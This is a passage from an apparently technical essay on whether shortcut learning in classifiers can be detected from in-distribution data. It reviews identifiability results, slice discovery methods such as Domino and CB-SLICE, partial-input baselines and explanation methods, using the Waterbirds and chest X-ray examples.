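Later methods make much the same assumption. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) trains twin networks on separate halves of the data and has each imitate the other's confident mistakes, on the grounds that spurious correlations are often easier and faster to learn. The groups found this way can work much better than groups labelled by people. On the paper's version of the coloured digits, worst-group accuracy was 69.7 per cent with the discovered groups and 10.1 per cent with the human-labelled ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a network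 learns the spurious feature first, stated as an inequality between the strengths of the two features. Success on the usual benchmarks is little evidence that this condition holds elsewhere, because benchmark designers tend to pair a simple shortcut, such as colour or background, with a more complicated core feature.

One attempt to avoid the impossibility result shows how easy it is to make an assumption of this kind without noticing. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for graphs, such as the structures of molecules, and offer two conditions for getting around it. The shortcut's link to the label must vary between environments, and the shortcut must be either the stronger predictor in all of them or the weaker in all of them. They write that the second condition resolves Lin and colleagues'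 example. But colour is the stronger predictor in every environment of both worlds, as the table of the two worlds shows. Both worlds meet both conditions and still produce the same data.

Chen and colleagues' proof separates the two worlds by also assuming that the shortcut has nothing in common between the examples a first model gets right and those it gets wrong. This assumption fails in the colour world, where a first model would follow colour, and shape would match the label equally often whether the model was right or wrong. Their method improved accuracy on all four of their artificial data sets, in one case from 42.7 to 72.5 per cent. However, none of the four reversed the roles of the features in another, so the experiment could not have exposed the problem.

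### What breaks the tie

With a record of each image's environment, the analyst could see the middle columns of the table, and ordinary error analysis would start to work. In the shape world, a classifier that follows colour is wrong on 20 per cent of the images from one environment and 10 per cent of those from the other. In the colour world, it is wrong on 15 per cent of the images from each. A hospital may therefore have the evidence it needs if it keeps the name of the scanner or clinic with each image when it pools them.

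Two environments are not always enough to tell which feature is spurious. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case in which one variable causes the outcome y and another is an effect of y, equal to s·y plus noise. With the variances used there, the best linear prediction of y from the effect has slope s/(s² + 1). If s is ½ in one environment and 2 in the other, the slope is 0.4 in both, and the effect looks as stable as the cause. A third environment with s = 1 would give a slope of 0.5 and show that the effect is not stable. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) reports a similar simulation, in which two sets of features appear stable across two environments but only one still does when a third is added.

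Often nobody has divided the data into environments, but each example carries a date, a location or some other side information. Lin and colleagues show how to use such an auxiliary variable Z. Their method searches for the division of the data by Z that makes the model's current features look least stable, and trains the model to withstand it. They prove that the method finds the core features, under some technical assumptions, if two conditions hold:

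- Once the core features are known, Z carries no further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division of the data by Z changes its relation to the label.

If either condition fails, the method can go wrong. In the land-cover task, dividing the data by location raised accuracy on the new continent from 58.3 to 66.1 per cent. Dividing by climate raised it only to 62.5 per cent, which Lin and colleagues attribute to a failure of the first condition, because climate itself helps predict what grows in a place. In another task, the model had to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, and gender was the shortcut. They withheld gender and supplied other attributes, such as youth or glasses. Accuracy under the least favourable test conditions was 47.6 per cent with one attribute, no better than with ordinary training, and 67.3 per cent with seven.

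The first condition is defined in terms of the core features, which the analyst is trying to find. Choosing Z therefore requires some prior knowledge of how the data came about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) likewise finds that inputs alone are not enough to distinguish core features from spurious ones, and adds a source label that correlates imperfectly with the environment.

In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) prove that attributes of the input can serve as Z if they are independent of the label but affect how the shortcut relates to it. Suppose each digit has a small mark in the border that shows its batch. The mark is unrelated to the label, but colour matches the label more often in some batches than in others, while shape matches it equally often in all of them. If colour were the cause of the label, the mark would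 have to influence the label too, and its influence would have to cancel out exactly in the overall figures. The proof relies on faithfulness, a common assumption in causal inference that such exact cancellations do not occur. The result is an exception to the claim that inputs and labels are never enough, but it requires a suitable attribute, and the two-feature digits have none.

### Environments that do not differ enough

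Collecting data from more places does not help identify a shortcut if its relationship to the label is the same in all of them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model in which each spurious feature equals the label times a strength μ, plus noise. If μ is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the core features. If ten hospitals all take most of their X-rays after inserting the drain, pooling their images gives no better evidence that the drain is spurious than using images from one hospital.

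When the environments do differ, the amount of data needed depends on how much they differ. Under some regularity assumptions, the number of examples needed from each environment grows with 1/γ², where γ measures how much the shortcut's behaviour varies between environments, so halving the variation quadruples the data required. In simulations whose standard setting had 20 features, four of them stable, increasing γ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of correctly chosen features from 20 per cent, about what random picking would achieve, to 100 per cent. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise developers to look for more varied environments before collecting more data from similar ones.

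Even where the data determine the answer, finding it may take too long. Gu and colleagues consider an analyst who knows the exact correlations among all variables in two environments, as if the sample were infinite, and wants to know whether any set of variables gives the same useful linear prediction in both. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, even when the core features are identifiable. No algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

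Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about learning from samples, but on a stronger assumption. They assume that in some prediction problems the label depends on a hidden combination of a few variables among many, which exhaustive search can find from a moderate number of examples but no fast algorithm can. They take such a problem and add a shortcut that varies between environments. A fast algorithm that recovered the core feature would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption. They note that known results in complexity theory motivate the assumption but do not imply it.

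Both results concern the worst case, so they do not show that a typical medical or text data set is hard. Zhou and colleagues list several kinds of structure for which fast methods are sufficient, and they place the coloured digits and other popular benchmarks roughly among these easier cases. The difficulty also lies in searching through the possible sets of variables, of which there are more than a billion with 30 variables. Checking one set is quick, because the analyst only has to fit the same predictor in each environment and compare the results. An analyst who already suspects a feature can therefore skip most of the search.

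### What analysts already know

The natural objection to the whole argument is that analysts do suspect particular features of being spurious, because they know more than the joint distribution of the data. A radiologist knows without data from a second hospital that a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray has no bearing on the patient's lungs.

The objection is right about practice, and it explains why people find shortcuts at all. But the radiologist's knowledge, like an environment label, comes from outside the data and rules out one of the two worlds. In the drain study, the model's errors showed only a pattern in the lungs it missed, and the radiologist used medical knowledge to interpret it. Someone without that training could have concluded that the model needed better information about drains.

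The knowledge also helps only once somebody has noticed the feature. Few people would predict that a lung classifier might use hospital tags, and the errors may not reveal this, since a well-fitted model's residuals average zero whether or not the tag is present. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that the patterns that mislead a model may be invisible to people, and radiologists can't judge whether a texture is spurious if they can't see it.

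Expert judgement is not always as clear as it is for a tag. Pezeshki and colleagues note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, some chest X-ray classifiers relied on the patient's position or age. Age is harder to dismiss than position because older patients do tend to fall more seriously ill, and a doctor might reasonably take it into account. Whether age is a shortcut depends on whether it has the same relationship to disease among the patients the hospital will use the classifier on, and the hospital can only learn that from those patients.

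## When held-out data contain examples that contradict the shortcut

Errors on held-out data can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut if the data contain enough examples that contradict the shortcut. This is the main limit on the thesis. The argument from identification does not rule it out, because that argument concerns only whether a feature is spurious. The radiologist in the drain study could see the pattern because one collapsed lung in five had no drain. Other test sets may contain only a few such cases, or none.

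### No conflict examples

Suppose the shortcut S and the core feature C agree on every input that the training distribution can produce. Then a model that applies some rule h to S and a model that applies the same rule to C give the same output on all of those inputs:

P(S = C) = 1 implies P(h(S) = h(C)) = 1 for every function h.

On an in-distribution test set of any size, the two models make the same mistakes and have the same residuals and confusion matrix (the table that counts examples by true and predicted label). If some labels are wrong, both models miss the same examples. The strict version of the thesis fully holds here. An analyst could tell that a classifier followed colour in the coloured digits, but the mistakes here do not show which feature the model uses.

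In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to tell triangles from squares using only orange triangles and green squares. They then tested it on green triangles and orange squares, where relying on colour gives the wrong answer. It classified only 6.2 per cent of the green triangles and 3.4 per cent of the orange squares correctly, so it had followed colour on more than 90 per cent of these examples. A test set from the same source as the training images would contain neither combination, so none of these mistakes would appear.

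### Rare conflict examples

Now let a fraction q of in-distribution examples be conflict examples. A test set of n independent examples contains none of them with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn).

If 0.1 per cent of examples contradict the shortcut, a test set of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them. An analyst needs about 3,000 examples for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a single mistake is weak evidence of a pattern, and a 95 per cent chance of finding at least ten contradicting examples requires a test set of almost 16,000.

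| Frequency of conflict examples | Chance of none in 1,000 | Test set for a 95% chance of one | Test set for a 95% chance of ten | Most they can add to total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 300 | 1,600 | 1 point |
| 0.1% | 37% | 3,000 | 16,000 | 0.1 points |
| 0.01% | 90% | 30,000 | 160,000 | 0.01 points |

The last column follows because each slice adds its frequency times its error rate to the total error rate. If conflict examples make up 0.1 per cent of the data, they add only 0.1 points even when the model gets all of them wrong. That is too small to detect with 1,000 test examples, where a measured error rate of 5 per cent has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

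Reading individual mistakes may not reveal the shortcut. Suppose a test set of 10,000 contains ten conflict examples, and the model misses all ten and 5 per cent of the rest. Only ten of its roughly 510 mistakes then involve the shortcut. An analyst who reads 50 mistakes chosen at random has a better than one in three chance of seeing none of those ten.

A few examples count as evidence of a shortcut only if the analyst already suspects the feature. Suppose a model with a 5 per cent error rate misses all three conflict examples an analyst checks. This is persuasive, because three examples picked without regard to difficulty would all be wrong only once in 8,000 times. But a search through 10,000 groups of three images would turn up about one such group by chance. In this weaker version of the thesis, the shortcut does leave a trace, but nobody can tell it from noise.

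A model gains more by relying on a shortcut that closely tracks the label. Such a shortcut also tends to be harder to detect, because fewer examples contradict it.

### Common conflict examples

Colour contradicts the label on 15 per cent of the coloured-digit images, and slicing works well on them. The table compares the best classifier, which predicts from colour, with one that predicts from shape.

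| Group of images | Share of images | Error rate, following colour | Error rate, following shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 15% | 25% |
| Colour is 1 | 50% | 15% | 25% |
| Colour is 0 | 50% | 15% | 25% |
| Shape and colour disagree | 32.5% | 34.6% | 65.4% |
| Shape and colour agree | 67.5% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Colour contradicts the label | 15% | 100% | 25% |
| Colour matches the label | 85% | 0% | 25% |

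Dividing the images by colour alone reveals nothing about either classifier, but dividing them by whether shape and colour disagree produces a slice where the classifier that follows colour has an error rate of 34.6 per cent. That slice mostly identifies images that are hard to classify. The residuals of the best in-distribution predictor still average zero on it, and no classifier that uses only shape and colour could make fewer mistakes there.

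Including the label in the definition of the slice separates the two classifiers, which the mean residuals of f* could not do. The classifier that follows colour is wrong on every image where colour contradicts the label and right on all the others. The classifier that follows shape is equally accurate on both groups.

Among images with colour 0, 15 per cent have label 1, and the residuals of f* on these average +0.73. The other 85 per cent have label 0, and their residuals average −0.13. Weighted by their shares, the two averages cancel exactly, so an analyst who groups images only by what is visible in them finds an average residual of zero. The analyst would see the two separate averages by also grouping by label.

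This slice shows that the model relies on the feature, but not whether the feature is spurious. The table would be the same in the colour world. Developers often repair a weak slice by giving its examples extra weight in training, but in that world, doing so with the conflict examples would teach the model to fit noise.

A higher error rate on examples that contradict the shortcut is weaker evidence of reliance in real data than in a constructed example. In the digits, shape is equally informative whether or not colour contradicts the label, so only reliance on colour can explain the difference in error rates. Real examples that contradict the shortcut may be harder to classify for other reasons, as the lungs without drains might have been.

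### How Domino searches for slices

An analyst can fill in such a table only after somebody has recorded the colour of each image. Eyuboglu and colleagues designed Domino, a slice discovery method, for cases where nobody has. It needs the images, their labels and the model's predictions, but not access to the model's internals.

Domino first uses a network trained on pairs of images and text to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For ordinary photographs this network is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images with captions. For X-rays, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar networks on the images and radiologists' reports. Images with similar content have similar embeddings, and a sentence that describes an image should have an embedding close to that of the image.

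It then sorts the images into clusters with a mixture model. The model assumes that each cluster j has its own typical embedding z, its own mix of true labels y and its own mix of predicted labels ŷ, and it chooses the clusters that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · [P(yᵢ | j) · P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ.

The exponent γ, which they set to 10, controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the content of the images. A high value favours clusters in which the model makes the same kind of mistake. If a bird detector has learned to rely on the sky, for example, a good cluster would contain pictures of empty sky with the label "no bird" and the prediction "bird".

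Domino fits 25 clusters and ranks them by how much the frequencies of the predicted labels differ from those of the true labels. The difference is as large as it can be in the cluster of empty skies and zero in any cluster without mistakes. If a model relies on a perfect shortcut and makes no other errors, the difference is zero in every cluster, so Domino has no basis for ranking them.

In its last step, Domino describes the slice in words. It averages the embeddings in the cluster, subtracts the average for the most common class, and picks the phrase from a long list that best matches the result. The subtraction is meant to keep Domino from describing every slice of birds as "bird".

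To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a data set, a trained model and at least one known weak slice. Domino identified 36 per cent of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In 706 of the cases, the label was correlated with another attribute, and the weak slice consisted of the examples where the two disagreed. Like the slice in the digits, these slices are defined using the label.

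These cases are favourable to error analysis in several ways. The correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. If two yes-or-no variables are each evenly split and have a correlation of α, they disagree on (1 − α)/2 of the examples, so between 10 and 40 per cent of the examples were conflict examples. That is well above the frequencies at which the arithmetic becomes difficult. The ten-point margin also excluded models with a smaller gap in accuracy. Domino always returns its top-ranked clusters, whether or not the model has a weak slice, so the 36 per cent does not measure false alarms.

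A much simpler method, sorting the examples by true and predicted label as a confusion matrix does, did better than Domino's clustering on the correlation slices in ordinary photographs. The coloured digits show why this can be enough. When the classifier follows colour, every image with label 1 that it classifies as 0 has colour 0, and every image with label 0 that it classifies as 1 has colour 1, so each kind of mistake is already a slice with only one colour. The analyst still has to work out what the images have in common. The phrase Domino ranked first named the attribute correctly in 41 per cent of the correlation cases with photographs.

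### One classifier, two sets of test images

Zhang and colleagues tried Domino on their triangle classifier twice. On in-distribution images, it did not find the green triangles or the orange squares because the data did not contain those failures. It found both on images from outside the training distribution, where the failures were present.

Domino found the slices but did not explain them, because none of the descriptions it generated for them mentioned colour. Its descriptions of in-distribution bird photographs were no better, and one referred to coast guards who appeared in none of the pictures. Domino also did not find pink triangles, a combination missing from the training data. Zhang and colleagues count this against it, but the classifier was right on 98.6 per cent of pink triangles, so they were not an error slice.

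DrML uses text descriptions in place of images that contradict the shortcut. It works for classifiers that take CLIP embeddings as input. Because CLIP places images and text in the same space, one can give such a classifier the embedding of the phrase "small green triangle" and see what it predicts.

Image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, so it is not obvious that a classifier trained on images should work on captions. Zhang and colleagues found that the offset between an image and its caption is nearly constant and perpendicular to the directions in which images differ from one another. Training does not push a classifier to put weight on a direction in which its inputs never vary. They prove that if the offset is exactly constant and perpendicular, and the image embeddings are centred in the remaining directions, a linear classifier trained with a regularised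 squared loss gives an image and its caption the same output.

To test the triangle classifier, they combined six colours, three sizes and two shapes into 36 descriptions and phrased each in 80 ways. They did the same with 200 bird species and four backgrounds for a classifier trained on Waterbirds. Waterbirds is a standard benchmark in which the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95 per cent of its training images, the bird appears on the matching background, water or land.

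| Slice | Accuracy predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 99.8% |

The text-based accuracy estimates were lowest for the conflict slices in both tasks, and for the birds they were close to the actual accuracy. For the shapes, they also wrongly flagged pink and red triangles as a weakness. The classifier's high accuracy on those triangles does not prove that it used shape there, since pink and red are nearer to orange than to green, and a classifier that followed colour might call them triangles anyway. Accuracy on pink squares would be more informative.

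Text can also point to the cause, though Domino's descriptions did not. Zhang and colleagues measured the average change in predicted probability when they added an attribute to a description. Adding "orange" raised the probability of a triangle by 0.37, and adding "green" lowered it by 0.33. Mentioning the ocean raised the probability of a waterbird by 0.31. Further training the bird classifier on descriptions of the slices it classified poorly raised its accuracy on real images of waterbirds on land from 32.3 to 55.6 per cent.

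This is consistent with the thesis, because the descriptions are not in-distribution data. The analyst writes the conflict examples. DrML can test only attributes that someone has listed, and Zhang and colleagues note that textures and other low-level features are hard to put into words. A person looking through the images is also most likely to overlook these features.

### The make-up of the Waterbirds test data

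Waterbirds is among the benchmarks on which researchers most often report that a method has found a shortcut. Of its 4,795 training images, 240 (5 per cent) are conflict examples. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *CB-SLICE* that the official validation and test sets are balanced so that background no longer predicts the type of bird. About half of the images in those sets are therefore conflict examples, ten times the share in training.

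The official test set is a *shifted test set* in the terms used here, not an in-distribution one, because the suspected shortcut relates to the label differently there than in training. Konforti and colleagues wanted to find failures under the training distribution, so they merged the two official sets and resampled them to match it. The table gives an ordinary network's accuracy on the resampled data. The numbers of mistakes are calculated from the other columns.

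| Group | Training images | Matched validation images | Accuracy | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,722 | 99.4% | 16 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 155 | 83.2% | 26 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 44 | 75.0% | 11 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 775 | 96.1% | 30 |

Conflict examples make up 5 per cent of the matched set but account for 37 of the roughly 83 mistakes. Someone with the background labels would see the problem at once. Without those labels, they might suspect it after seeing that 26 of the 42 misclassified landbirds were on water, but only 11 of the 41 misclassified waterbirds were on land, which would not suggest a shortcut.

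Suppose we test the same network on a balanced set, with half of each class on each background, and its accuracy in each group is unchanged. About 97 per cent of the misclassified landbirds would be on water, and about 87 per cent of the misclassified waterbirds would be on land. Sorting the mistakes by true class would be enough to produce two slices, each with nearly all its images on one background. The total error rate would also rise from 2.2 to about 10 per cent, giving a developer a reason to look at the mistakes.

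Success on the official splits therefore shows that a method can find a slice containing half the images, but it is weak evidence about held-out data that resemble the training set. Published scores for the two kinds of data differ, as expected. The usual measure is precision at 10. For each known slice, researchers take the discovered slice that matches it best and count how many of its ten top-ranked examples belong to the known slice. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists a Waterbirds score of 1.00 for four methods, including Domino and its own, with the competitors' figures taken from earlier papers. On the matched set, Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 for Domino with an ordinary network, and the matching slices as a whole contained only 5 per cent of the right images. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the mix of test images could account for much of the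 gap. Simply sorting the matched set's mistakes by true class would score about 0.44.

### Newer slice discovery methods

Recent methods are better at describing slices and at separating them from other mistakes, but their published tests still rely on plenty of examples that the model gets wrong.

Konforti and colleagues propose CB-SLICE, a method for concept bottleneck models. These models first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE takes the misclassified images and checks which concepts would change the model's output most if their predicted values changed. It clusters the images by the model's predictions for those concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that define it. By changing the concepts and measuring the effect on the output, CB-SLICE tests the model's reliance on them directly, in addition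 to examining its errors.

On the matched Waterbirds data, it scored 0.78 and 0.83 for two versions of the bottleneck model, while Domino scored 0.72 and 0.62. Part of this advantage arises because it starts with only the mistakes, while Domino clusters all the images. Sorting the mistakes by true class would give a little over 0.5 for the version with the higher score.

CB-SLICE can also show that an obvious explanation for a model's errors is incomplete. In one slice, the model had mistaken landbirds for waterbirds. Background was part of the reason, but the model correctly classified about 80 per cent of landbirds on water. In the mistakes, it had also wrongly predicted "medium size", and 94 per cent of the images with that concept show waterbirds. But the method can name only concepts that somebody has annotated, which for Waterbirds were 112 parts and features of birds, plus the four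 backgrounds that Konforti and colleagues added.

All four validation sets in the CB-SLICE experiments contained examples that contradicted the correlation. One of the smallest groups was in a task that required adding two handwritten digits. Pairs of ones were usually red, and only 25 of the 3,775 validation images, or 0.7 per cent, showed a pair of ones that was not red. The bottleneck models got all 25 wrong, and CB-SLICE scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on this data set. So a small slice can still be found if the model fails on all of it and makes few other mistakes. In the jointly trained version, those 25 images made up about a fifth of the errors. At a frequency of 0.1 per cent, a validation set of the same size would have contained about four such images.

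In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) also study collapsed lungs, extending Domino to use radiologists' reports and the technical data stored with each X-ray. To create a shortcut, they trained classifiers on data in which medical devices had a correlation of 0.7 with the absence of a collapse, the reverse of the pattern in hospital archives. Precision at 10 was 0.57 with images alone and 0.64 with images and technical data. Without clustering, the share of all mistakes that had the relevant attribute was 0.47. The reports helped name the cause, because the words that distinguished the slice included "tube" and "line" in every variant.

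Liu and colleagues fixed the share of examples from the weak group at 20 per cent in every test set. With devices and diagnoses each evenly split, a correlation of 0.7 would make only 15 per cent of the images conflict examples, so the test sets probably had a higher proportion of failures than the training data. In a separate experiment with mislabelled training images, Liu and colleagues raised the weak group's share from 20 to 30 per cent, which improved the results for every kind of input, and they conclude that the amount of test data limits the method.

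The GH-ESD method of Zhang, Wang and colleagues starts with guesses about how a vision model might fail and then tests them. Given a description of the task, a language model proposes possible failures, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". It proposes more from captions of the actual images. A second model scores how well each image, or each object in it, fits a proposal. GH-ESD keeps the proposal only if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

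On a benchmark of object detection mistakes, precision at 10 was 0.62 when proposals drew on the language model's general knowledge, 0.21 when they drew on the images, and 0.73 when they drew on both. This fits the last section's conclusion that much of what analysts know about shortcuts comes from outside the data. Such proposals may also help with features that no radiologist or engineer would think to check.

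Checking a proposal still requires matching images. The data contained too few examples of "cars occluded severely by trees" to decide either way, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that statistical analysis may not reveal failures that are scarce in the evaluation data. A language model could easily propose "collapsed lung without a chest drain", but a hospital with no such X-rays in its archive could not test the proposal.

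## In-distribution evidence other than errors: partial inputs, explanations and repeated training

A developer whose archive contains too few conflict examples can still learn from the rest of it. The thesis concerns errors, and a good classifier makes few of them. The developer can train a model on part of each input to see how well that part predicts the label, examine what the classifier responded to when it was right, or retrain the classifier and compare the results. If these methods detect shortcuts, it may not matter much that the errors reveal so little.

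### Models that see only part of the input

A *partial-input baseline* is a model given only part of the input, which should not be enough to do the task. If the model still does much better than guessing, the data contain an unintended way to predict the label.

The best-known case is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The label describes a relation between the sentences, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about it. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a network on the hypotheses alone in ten datasets. On SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs, it was right 69.0 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label.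 It clearly beat that rule on six of the ten datasets, and on one of those it scored 86.6 per cent, six points above the best published result.

Much of this probably comes from how SNLI was made. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit each label, and many of these hypotheses contain words that occur mostly with one label. Hypothesis-only baselines remain in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds one on a more recent language model. One could test a news classifier in the same way by giving it only an article's metadata.

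A partial-input baseline measures the data, so its score doesn't depend on the model under examination. In the coloured digits, a classifier that sees only colour scores 85 per cent, whether the developer's own model follows colour or shape. The best SNLI model listed by Poliak and colleagues scored 89.3 per cent and read both sentences. On examples with telltale words, it may have used those words or compared the sentences. A high baseline score also doesn't prove that the cue is spurious. Poliak and colleagues accept that a model might judge some hypotheses from general knowledge of the world, which would remain valid elsewhere.

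A low score is not much reassurance either. A model that sees only the hypothesis can't use a shortcut that depends on both sentences, such as how many words they share. On one of the datasets where the baseline did no better than always guessing the most common label, the best published model didn't either, so the network may have been too weak for the task.

### A cue that training did not measurably pick up

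*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) reports an experiment on the separate question of whether a model learns an available cue. It used GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training language models to reason. The set's developers made each question by hiding a passage of a real document, which became the right answer, and having a language model write the wrong ones. A model could therefore learn to recognise the original text and skip the reasoning.

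Xin first trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of text using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Its AUC was 0.562 over 315,499 answer options, and about 0.58 for mathematics and science. For code it was 0.416, worse than guessing. Xin read ten of the code questions and found that the wrong answers changed a single token of the right one, for example by turning < into >, which leaves almost no difference in style.

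Xin then trained one copy of a small language model on the original questions and another on a paraphrased version without the cue. Xin tested both models on paraphrased questions before and after restoring the original wording of one wrong option. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the model trained on the original questions and by 2.7 points for the other, so training on the original questions did not seem to make the model more reliant on the cue.

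This is weak evidence that the cue is harmless. Xin trained each model once, for only 60 steps. With 900 test questions, the difference between 2.1 and 2.7 points amounts to about five answers. The models scored 28 and 30 per cent on the original questions, where guessing would give 25, so they had hardly learned to answer them by any method. The test is also flawed because all the wrong options are synthetic. Restoring the wording of one does not make it look like original text, so a model that had learned to prefer original text would be no more likely to choose it. A real conflict example would need a wrong answer written by a person. The experiment's design, which separates detecting a cue from using it, is more useful than its result.

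### Explanations of correct predictions

Explanation methods try to identify what led a model to a particular output, either by looking inside the model or by altering the input and recording how the output changes. They apply to correct predictions as well as mistakes, and a shortcut mostly produces correct predictions. If the shortcut and the core feature always agree, errors contain no information about which one the model uses. Explanation methods might still detect the difference, because a model that uses the shortcut computes its outputs differently from a model that uses the core feature.

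Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this helps someone who does not know what the shortcut is. They used three tasks: judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. In each, they planted a signal (a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class.

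To check that a model had learned the signal, they defined a *spurious score*. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the signal's class j, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction changed to j:

score = P(f(x with signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j).

They called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Despite its name, the score measures how much a model relies on a signal, not whether that signal is spurious.

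Only someone who knows the signal can calculate this score. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared three families of explanation that a user might try without that knowledge:

- *Feature attribution* produces a heat map of the pixels that most affect the output. They tested four versions.
- *Concept activation* measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as the wrist, that the user defines with example images.
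- *Training-point ranking* lists the training images that most influenced the model's result on a given test image.

They scored the similarity of heat maps, counting 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four attribution methods for the bone-age task.

| Heat maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on images with the signal, against a map of the signal alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
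| Spurious against normal model, on images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Spurious against normal model, on images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag when a model relied on it and the image contained it, but they hardly showed the blur. Normal models also produced heat maps that resembled the tag, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, even though adding the tag rarely changed their predictions. So an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not be sure that the model used it.

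The last row represents an engineer who has only images without the signal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this engineer would get no warning from the heat maps. The figures for the tag are less clear than that conclusion suggests. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the two models' heat maps did differ, but the maps of two normal models trained separately might differ too.

Concept activation revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically. It missed the blur even when they tested for it, and the scores for ordinary concepts did not reveal a problem. Training-point ranking worked for all three signals if the user picked a test image containing the signal, because the top-ranked training images then tended to contain it too. A user who did not know to look for the signal might instead check how many of those images belonged to the correct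 class. That share rose for spurious models, which would make them look more trustworthy.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. Each participant saw either one type of explanation or only the model's predictions, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. Only one of the two groups knew that there might be spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

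| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No method was effective for participants who had no warning. Heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, which is not a rejection. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. About half of the 200 participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might do better. But the laboratory measurements suggest that specialists would also have trouble with a signal they could not see, such as the blur.

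### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these measurements understate what explanations contain. They show that the similarity scale can mislead. In a toy task, a heat map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the first row of the heat-map table, and a perfect heat map scored 1.

Their alternative replaces the human judge with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to identify which kind of model an explanation came from, then tested it on explanations from the other 60 models. The classifier's test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, so an explanation method that provides no relevant information scores about 0.5.

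On two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, the scores ranged from 0.57 to 1.00. For heat maps from one collection, the classifier was at least 98 per cent accurate even on images that lacked the signal and belonged to other classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heat maps that would help a person make the same judgement.

This shows that explanations can contain traces of a shortcut that people miss, but it does not help an engineer who has only one model to check. The classifier learned from 140 models whose status the researchers knew, and the models it judged had the same kind of signal. To build such a training set, the engineer would already have to know which shortcut to look for.

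### Searching many explanations for a recurring cue

Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, note that people mostly examine heat maps one image at a time and assume the cue is visible. More recent methods look for patterns across many explanations.

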